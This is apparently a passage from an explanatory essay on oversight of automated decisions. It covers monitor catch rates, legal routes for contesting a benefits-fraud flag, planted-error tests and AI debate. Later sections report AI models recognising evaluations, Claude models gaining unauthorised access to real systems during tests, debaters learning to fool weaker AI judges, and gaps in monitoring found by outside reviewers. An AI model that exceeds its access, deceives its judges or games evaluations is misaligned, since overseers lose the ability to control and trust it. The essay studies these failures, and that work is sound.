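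If a monitor catches a share s of harmful sessions, and its misses are independent of each other, the chance that it misses all n harmful sessions is (1 − s)ⁿ. The table shows the largest n for which this chance is at least 5%.

| The monitor's catch rate | Harmful sessions there could be, though it found none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If a monitor with a 90% catch rate finds no harmful sessions, that is excellent evidence that there were almost none. With a 1% catch rate, the same result could occur even if there were hundreds. A safety claim that omits the catch rate is therefore very little evidence of safety, even if the monitor covered millions of sessions.

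The table's figures also hold only if one miss does not make another more likely. If an agent and its monitor share a flaw, the agent could misbehave in the same way in every session without being flagged. The catch rate must also include harm in sessions the monitor does not cover. A monitor that covers 80% of sessions and catches 90% of the harm in them catches 72% overall, or less if harm is more common in the other 20%.

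A company can measure a monitor's catch rate by testing it on sessions known to be harmful. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that catches all of 300 such sessions probably misses no more than about 1% of similar sessions. But the company needs reason to think that real harm would resemble the tests. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among its methods. Recorded incidents are realistic, but all of them were noticed, so a monitor may do better on them than on incidents that went unnoticed. Khullar and colleagues' results are a reason to include harmful actions that the monitored agent has itself just produced.

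A measured catch rate may also go out of date. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Outside testers have found gaps in such monitoring, for example in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). A company also needs to measure the catch rate again when it replaces its agent or its monitor.

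A company could instead have people read a random sample of the sessions that its monitor cleared. This doesn't require anyone to guess what harm will look like, but it takes a very large sample when harm is rare. In the example, 10 of the almost 999,000 cleared sessions are harmful. A reviewer who reads 1,000 cleared sessions has about a 1% chance of reading a harmful one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 259,000, and would still have to recognise the harm.

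## What a challenger needs to contest an output

A person whom a machine wrongly flags has every reason to object, but she may not know that a machine was involved, what it found or who could overrule it. Suppose the cashier, having lost her job at the shop, claims benefits and picks up shifts at a warehouse. She reports all her earnings. The warehouse files its payroll late one month, so the benefits agency's records show two months' wages in March, £1,800 instead of £900. A model that predicts fraud gives her a high risk score, and the agency stops her payments until she can prove what she earned. To overturn this, she needs to:

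1. find out that a machine was involved;
2. get its reasons and the records it used;
3. have somebody test the system, if the reasons and records do not settle the matter;
4. be heard by a person who can change the result;
5. win without having to prove a fault inside a system that the agency or its supplier holds.

### Finding out that a machine was involved

The agency's letter may say only that it is reviewing her claim. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people if they make decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

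If a caseworker looks at the score and clicks "suspend", the agency can say that a person decided, and therefore that the decision was not "solely" automated.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court handling the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a bank "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how the score was produced.

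The same reasoning could apply to caseworkers who suspend nearly everyone with a high score, although *SCHUFA* concerned two separate organisations. But the cashier would need to know how often caseworkers go against the score, which only the agency knows. The court also did not set a percentage.

Benefits decisions also have weaker protection under Article 22 than loan decisions. The article expressly guarantees human intervention and a right to contest the decision when the organisation relies on a contract or consent. A benefits agency will usually rely on a law instead, and the safeguards then depend on that law.

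The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so they would still cover many disability claims. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, for all other decisions, people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

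Under the new rules, the agency must give the cashier information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But she gets these safeguards only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Under the Act, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is close to the question in *SCHUFA*. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying that certain cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

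In practice, the organisation is the first to judge whether the rules apply to it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, notes in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that many organisations label their systems "decision support". It cites a 2024 survey in which 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Not all of these labels are accurate. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, when the evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. An organisation that mislabels its system sends no notice, so the people affected don't find out that they could dispute the label.

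A separate version of the rules covers law enforcement and may apply if the agency's fraud investigators made the decision. They can withhold all four safeguards, including the notice, when necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, though the cashier might never know that they reconsidered it.

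She could look at the government's public register of algorithmic tools, which listed more than 100 systems in November 2025, including one for Universal Credit risk scoring. She would learn from the register that such a tool exists, but not whether it had flagged her.

### Getting reasons and records

In another case about credit scores, a phone company refused an Austrian woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, and said it had given certain data about her equal weight.

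In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman whose creditworthiness had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit-scoring firm had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

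An explanation of that kind would help the cashier a great deal. If the agency wrote, "We would not have flagged you if your March wages had been £900 instead of £1,800", she could check her payslips and see the mistake. The GDPR also gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, which should include the March entry.

It would help much less if the data were right and the inference wrong. Suppose the model had flagged her because her hours vary from week to week. The agency could truthfully tell her that steadier hours would have produced a lower score. She would know what triggered the flag, but not whether people with irregular hours are more likely to commit fraud.

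CK's case also shows that this right can take years to enforce, which is longer than most people living without benefits could wait. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a proper explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused, saying the firm had already done enough, though the firm had supplied nothing more since the ruling. The CJEU did not rule until February 2025, and the case then had to go back to a court in Vienna.

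Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a second right to an explanation, which applies even if a caseworker made the decision. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, if the person affected believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

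Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, did not postpone Article 86, but the agency could argue that there are no high-risk systems yet for the right to apply to. The cashier could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, and that legislators postponed other provisions by number and could have done the same with this one.

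Even if she won that argument, an agency with an old model could say that it owes her no explanation yet. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly, and gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring theirs into line.

Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the Act since 27 July 2026, according to the law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These actions could spare individuals the cost of enforcing their rights, but they are against businesses, so they would be more use to people a bank has turned down than to someone in dispute with a benefits agency.

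### Reading the code and testing the program

If explanations and records do not settle the matter, somebody has to examine the system itself. Suppliers usually object that its workings are a trade secret.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a state appeal court considered this objection to a request for TrueAllele's source code, the text its programmers wrote. TrueAllele was one of the two DNA programs in the Hillary case. Prosecutors wanted to use its results against Pickett, and his lawyers wanted an independent expert to read the code before a hearing on whether the results were admissible. The trial judge denied the request.

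The appeal court reversed that decision, holding that without the code, a defendant's right to present a complete defence "may be substantially compromised" (quoted in LexBlog). It sent the case back so that the trial judge could require the company to produce the code under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled Source Code Novel Probabilistic Genotyping* lists the penalties the court had in mind for leaks, including suspension of a licence and criminal contempt.

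Other courts had refused such requests, many of them relying on a Pennsylvania decision that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. The New Jersey judges called this line of cases a "house of cards", because later courts had repeated the point without examining it. The rival company STRmix (2021) complained that several of the briefs supporting Pickett, which the judges used as sources, contained incorrect information about its own software.

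The CJEU requires an organisation that claims a trade secret to give the information to the court or the data protection regulator, which then decides how much the individual may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Review by a court or regulator is better than a flat refusal, but a judge who reads the secret material alone may not notice what is wrong with it, whereas under *Pickett* an expert working for the defence reads it.

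Reading code can reveal faults that tests miss. MDMC's *New Jersey Appellate Division Compels Discovery of Source Code of Software* notes that *Pickett* followed a 2008 New Jersey ruling that a manufacturer had to disclose the code of its breath-testing machine. The experts who read that code found an error that could affect the result only when a driver had to give a third breath sample. Tests with the usual two samples would not have revealed it.

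But the Pennsylvania court was right that testing can reveal things that reading the code cannot. This is especially true of machine learning, because a model stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that mean little to a reader.

| What the cashier wants to know | Reading the code | Testing the program |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fault appear in rare conditions? | Often the best way to find it | Only if a test reproduces those conditions |
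| Did the late payroll file cause her flag? | Hard to tell for a learned model | Run her record again with £900 in March |
| How often does it flag honest people? | Cannot show this | Run it on claims that investigators have already checked |
| Is it worse for people with irregular hours? | Only if somebody wrote a rule about hours | Compare the two groups' error rates |

Suppose an expert runs the model on 1,900 claims known to be honest. It flags 17 of the 1,700 people with steady hours and 30 of the 200 with irregular hours. The overall false-alarm rate is about 2.5%, which the agency might consider acceptable. But the rate is 15% for people with irregular hours, like the cashier, and 1% for everyone else. The expert could learn this without seeing the code, so a supplier could allow the test and keep its trade secret.

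The test needs a set of claims that somebody has checked regardless of their scores. If the agency investigates only the people its model flags, it will not know which of the others were honest. The test also needs the version of the model that produced the flag, which the agency may have replaced.

Access of either kind is still rare for someone in the cashier's position. Vercammen (2021), in *State v Pickett defendant can have scientific evidence such as machine*, describes *Pickett* as the first case of its kind in New Jersey. It concerned a hearing on new scientific evidence in a criminal prosecution, and it gives no rights to a person appealing against a benefits decision, who may have no lawyer, let alone an expert.

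### When software chooses what the defence sees

If the agency prosecutes the cashier in England, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping hers. The agency may hold a million emails and log entries, and prosecutors increasingly want software to pick out the relevant ones.

The government is encouraging this. An independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, *Disclosure in the Digital Age*, made 45 recommendations in March 2025. The Home Office's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026) responded in January by committing to use technology to manage digital material, reduce paperwork and free up police time. It also promised "robust safeguards", which it did not specify, full regard for the rights of the defence, and a full response by 20 May. Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms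 May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* describes the reforms as giving prosecutors powerful new AI tools that could ease investigators' work in economic crime cases but change the contest with defence lawyers.

There is a good case for such tools, because nobody can read a million documents carefully, and a tired police officer will miss some too. If the defence could use the same software, the cashier's solicitor might be able to search records that would otherwise be too numerous for her to use.

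The cashier cannot dispute the omission of an email she does not know exists. The tool may also search for the wrong thing. If the prosecution sets it to find evidence of undeclared earnings, it may exclude a message saying "warehouse payroll late again" as routine IT correspondence.

Checking a sample of the rejected documents can fail to reveal that the tool missed helpful ones. Suppose 400 of the million documents would help the defence, and an officer reads 3,000 rejected ones at random and finds none that would help. By the 3/n rule, up to about one in 1,000 of the rejected documents could be helpful, or roughly 1,000 in all. Even if the tool had missed all 400, the officer would have about a 30% chance of finding none.

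A better test would be to add documents that both sides agree are helpful and see how many the tool finds. The defence could also suggest what to search for, much as in the two-stage disclosure scheme that Marshall and others proposed. If no one is required to measure what the tool misses, a court may presume that it worked.

### A reviewer who can change the result

Most challenges to automated decisions go to a reviewer in the same organisation, not to a court. In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says the reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's limitations, and see both the data it used and any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation should record how the reviewer reached a conclusion. Spot checks do not count as this kind of review, because the affected person must be able to request it.

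If the cashier's agency followed this guidance, she would have a good chance of contesting the output successfully. The guidance requires the agency to give reasons specific to her case, so she would know which payslips to send. The reviewer would compare them with the March entry and see that it counted two months' wages as one month's.

The agency has a month to respond and can take two more if the case is complex or she makes several requests, which is a long time to go without income. The guidance was also only a draft when the ICO published it in March 2026. It is meant to inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Regulations requiring the ICO to prepare that code came into force on 12 May, and the code was expected later in the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new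 guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

EU law may change too. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process as of 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

An internal reviewer may also be reluctant to contradict colleagues or the model. At Adelphi University, the officer who had found Orion Newby responsible for using AI also rejected his appeal. A tribunal is more independent, but under British benefits law the cashier must normally ask the department to reconsider before appealing to one. She generally cannot appeal against a suspension, only against a later decision to reduce or end her award. A tribunal also decides one case at a time, so the Robodebt rulings did not stop the Australian government from using the same method on everyone else.

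### A presumption against the maker

Neither Article 22 nor the UK's replacement assigns the burden of proof when a person contests a decision. A reviewer could listen to the cashier and still uphold the flag because she had not shown that the model was wrong. In British benefits law, a department must generally show grounds for cutting an existing award. But it can suspend payments while it asks the claimant for information, and end the award if she does not supply it, so in practice she may still have to disprove the flag.

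The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses a similar problem for people harmed by defective products. It makes manufacturers liable even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

Suppose faulty software in an insulin pump gives a patient too large a dose. She must normally prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can easily understand.

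The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the pump broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use;
- despite the disclosure, technical complexity or a similar obstacle makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that a defect is likely.

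In the last situation, the court can also presume that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Like the English presumption of reliability, the directive requires the challenger to produce some evidence first. But it then gives her access to the manufacturer's records, and withholding them weakens the manufacturer's case. Under a similar rule, the Post Office could not have withheld the Known Error Log and still relied on a presumption that Horizon worked.

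Under this rule, a manufacturer must disclose only the evidence it has, so one that kept poor records can comply by handing over very little. The patient would then have to rely on the provision about excessive difficulty, and how much this helps depends on the country. In Germany, where a civil court must normally be fully convinced of a fact, the provision makes a real difference because the patient needs to show only that a defect is likely. In Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not, the provision may change very little.

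The directive would rarely help the cashier. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as missed benefit payments. If the wrongful accusation had made her clinically depressed, she could try to sue the developer, but she would have to persuade a court that a fraud model which flags honest people is unsafe as the directive defines it. A proposed AI Liability Directive could have made some other claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The 2024 directive does not apply in Great Britain.

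### What appeal figures show

The UK's rules do not require organisations to publish how many people contest automated decisions or how many succeed. The ICO's draft guidance advises organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because regular reversals may mean the system is performing badly.

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, though they mix automated and human decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older people denied about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of those denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. In a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital, the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2%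 of policyholders appeal against denials, and that more than 90% of the denials they appeal are reversed. The company disputes the claims. People who appealed against MiDAS's fraud findings also usually won.

An organisation might point to a low appeal rate as evidence that its decisions are usually right. But suppose a model causes 1,000 people to lose their benefits, 400 of them wrongly. One in five of the innocent people appeals, and so does one in 20 of the others, which makes 80 appeals from innocent people and 30 from the rest. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, the results look like this:

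| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of decisions that people appealed | 11% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 73% |
| Share of all decisions that a tribunal reversed | 8% |
| Share of all decisions that were wrong | 40% |

The appeals show only that at least 80 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong and at least 30 were right, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 97%. The agency would be mistaken to say that only 8% were wrong, because that assumes all 890 decisions that people did not appeal were right, and a campaigner would be mistaken to say that 73% were, because that assumes those decisions were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

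The same calculation for the Medicare Advantage figures gives a range of about 10% to 98%. Even the lower figure needs some caution, since an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor sent new information, not because the first decision was unreasonable given the evidence it had.

People may accept a wrong decision because they never learned that a machine was involved, could not understand the reasons, missed the deadline or needed to spend their time finding work. Each of these obstacles lowers the appeal rate without making the model more accurate. A low rate would be good evidence of accuracy only if we knew that most people with a wrong decision appeal. To estimate how many of the other 890 decisions were wrong, somebody would have to re-examine a random sample of them.

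## Checks that do not depend on a complaint

In the benefits example, a model caused 1,000 people to lose their money, 400 of them wrongly, and 890 never appealed. Suppose the agency picks 100 of those 890 at random and investigates each case from scratch. It should find about 36 wrong decisions. Allowing for chance, it could conclude that between 27% and 45% of the 890 decisions were wrong, and between about 32% and 48% of all 1,000. From the appeals alone, it could conclude only that between 8% and 97% of the 1,000 were wrong.

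The agency can learn this even though none of the 890 objected. It can find wrongful clearances the same way, though hardly anyone complains about those. But people have to do the checking, and they tend to defer to the machine they are checking.

### Telling overseers about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to address this tendency. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Like the other postponed rules, this one will not apply to a benefits agency's fraud model until December 2027.

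People who know about a bias can still have it. Skitka's students showed it after she had warned them about the computer aid's errors, and so did the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who had trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier add that the Act focuses on providers, and so does too little about the design and context that cause the bias. For example, the agency using a system decides how many files a caseworker must clear in a day, and a warning in the provider's manual does not change that number.

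The Act does require more than awareness. Organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces, two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control. But two people comparing the same pair of lookalikes may well make the same mistake. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many of a machine's errors its overseers catch, though a regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" if nobody knows that number.

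### Deciding before seeing the output

A simple way to keep a machine from influencing a reviewer is to hide its answer until she has recorded her own. The cashier's caseworker would read the file and write down whether it suggested fraud before seeing the score. She might notice that the wages for March were exactly double those for every other month. If she had already seen a high score, she might take the same entry as confirmation of fraud.

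In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on AI advice. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that lets its staff choose the design may end up with a less effective one.

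Committing to an answer can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The method therefore suits cases where the reviewer knows something that the machine doesn't. If the machine has the same information and is much more accurate, her reluctance to change her answer could cause more errors than her independence prevents.

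Blind review also fails if the caseworker can guess the model's output. If her queue contains only flagged claims, she knows what the model concluded before she opens a file. The agency would have to mix in claims that the model cleared, which takes staff time but also provides a check on the clearances.

Busy staff can turn the first judgment into a formality, for example by typing "possible fraud" every time and changing it once the score appears. The agency can detect this from its own records. In an earlier example, a person and a more accurate program disagreed on 236 questions in 1,000. If similar reviewers' first answers differ from the machine's only 5 times in 1,000, they have probably found a way to see its answer early or learned to predict it.

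### Re-examining decisions that nobody disputed

Federal rules already require each American state to investigate random samples of its decisions on unemployment claims, including some denials. Michigan had this duty while MiDAS was producing false findings of fraud. Sampling protects people only if the sample includes the kind of decision that is going wrong and somebody acts on the results.

The re-examiner must also check whether the decision was correct, not just whether it followed policy. Checking a random sample of Robodebt files for compliance with policy would have revealed almost nothing, because the error was in the policy. Finding out what each person had really earned is slow, so re-examiners tend to check only that the file contains the right forms. An agency can guard against this by recording what new evidence each re-examiner obtained, since re-examiners who usually obtain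 none are not investigating.

When errors are very rare, a random sample finds hardly any, as with the 10 harmful sessions that the AI company's monitor cleared. Suppose five of those 10 are among the 10,000 cleared sessions that came closest to being flagged. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of those 10,000 has about a 41% chance of reading at least one harmful session, compared with about 1% for 1,000 picked at random from all the cleared sessions. The company should still sample the rest, since the monitor will give its lowest scores to the kinds of harm it doesn't recognise at all.

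### Planting errors in the queue

An institution can also test its reviewers by giving them outputs it knows are wrong. In an illustrative case, a reviewer checks every output of a model that is wrong 2% of the time. Over several months, the institution slips 200 known errors into her queue, and she catches 60, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 24% to 36%.

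In 10,000 ordinary outputs there will be about 200 errors. If the reviewer catches 30% of those too, she will correct 60 and miss 140, lowering the error rate only from 2% to about 1.4%. Across the range for her catch rate, the result would be between 1.3% and 1.5%. The agency may have told the public, accurately, that a person checks every decision, even though most of the errors would remain.

Without the test, her manager would see only that she overturned 60 of 10,000 outputs, and might conclude that the model is 99.4% accurate. With the test, he can divide that 0.6% by her 30% detection rate to get the true error rate of 2%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

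The calculation also assumes that she never changes a correct output to a wrong one. If she wrongly overturned just 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, she would add 98 errors while removing 60, and the error rate would rise to about 2.4%. Above about 0.6%, she would add more errors than she removed. The agency therefore also needs to plant outputs that it knows are correct.

Airports have long used planted errors. Software can add a fake image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the screener stops the bag. Airports also face undercover tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that American testers had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

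Planting errors can itself improve detection, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found that people in a laboratory version of baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. The agency's reviewer sees more errors than usual during the test, so she may catch more of them. If the agency stops planting errors but keeps quoting the test's 30% figure, it will probably overstate the share she catches.

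Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, especially if old ones are reused or an invented claimant's details are slightly too neat. The result then measures how well they spot tests. AI systems can also recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

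A real incident can sometimes serve as a planted error. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found those three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

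Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so an incident of another kind might look quite different to Claude.

### Paying somebody to disagree

Planted errors measure how closely people check but give them no reason to do it well. An institution could instead pay an opponent to argue that the output is wrong. The opponent would receive a random selection of the agency's decisions, including some clearances, look for evidence against them, and present it to whoever decides. This would give people who never complained something like the advocate they would have had in court.

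An appointed opponent can easily end up objecting just for show. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found that groups produced more and better ideas with a real dissenter than with someone playing devil's advocate. An opponent on a fixed salary may settle for two routine objections per file, while one paid per objection may object to everything. It would make more sense to pay for objections that are upheld in a fresh investigation, as long as the people the opponent criticises don't run it.

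Researchers have tested a version of this in which AI systems argue with each other. In the debate method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early results for debate between AIs were promising when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about a story that only the AI debaters could read and quote from. The judges' accuracy was 88% after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker models acting as judges, it rose from 48% to 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no private text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.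 In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged COVID-19 claims about ten percentage points more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. The researchers chose 10 scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, that most people know little about, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which defended either the true statement or the false one. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject.

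| Judge | Right before | Right after | Unlikely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The debates clearly improved people's accuracy, but only from worse than a coin toss to slightly better than one. The percentages are based on only 92 people, so the final 57.6% could be due to chance. But confident answers were more often right. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An agency could act on confident judgments and investigate the rest, though only about a quarter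 of the answers were that confident.

Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers in a vote that gave more weight to the confident ones. Discussing the debate in a group brought no improvement.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the true belief and others the false one, then had panels of three talk until they agreed. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that did not have to agree, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief switched to it 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. This fits the earlier evidence that similar models share mistakes.

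Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and others, training models to debate in front of a weaker AI judge made the models more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to fool the judge. In the other, by Elasky and others, debate helped only when the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

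A caseworker who reads only the fraud model's reasons for flagging the cashier is in much the same position as the people with a single adviser. A second AI system could argue the cashier's side, but if both systems work from the agency's records, both will use the figure of £1,800 for her March earnings. To win the argument, the second system would need evidence the caseworker has not seen, such as the warehouse's payroll dates.

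### Letting outsiders in

Every check described so far leaves the institution in charge of testing itself, and the institution can stop the testing at any time. In 2012 the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to look into complaints about Horizon. In its 2013 interim report, Second Sight disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office publicised the lack of evidence for system-wide problems. Second Sight later complained that the Post Office would not give it full access to prosecution files. The Post Office ended the firm's contract in March 2015.

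AI companies have started to invite outside reviewers too. The best-documented case is the review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's opinion of the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals nobody intended them to have. The argument consists of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

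The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could not run their own tests or search the company's records. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement may therefore not apply to the next model, which could be more capable.

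Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A monitor with an unknown catch rate poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without those examples, a reader of the public report would not have known to doubt it on that point.

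METR's other reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 came with different terms.

| | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Review and edit it |
| October, the misalignment review | The internal risk report alone | Veto or redact it, though it did neither |
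| November, a study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information |

METR's summary (2026) disclosed the terms of the September test, which was unpaid. The wider access in November followed from an agreement that gives METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic announced it in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto, but Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

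METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company used that power to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The reviewers had seen little in October and saw a great deal in November, but they could no longer publish everything they wrote and had to ask readers to take much of it on trust.

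SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties could disqualify a financial auditor.

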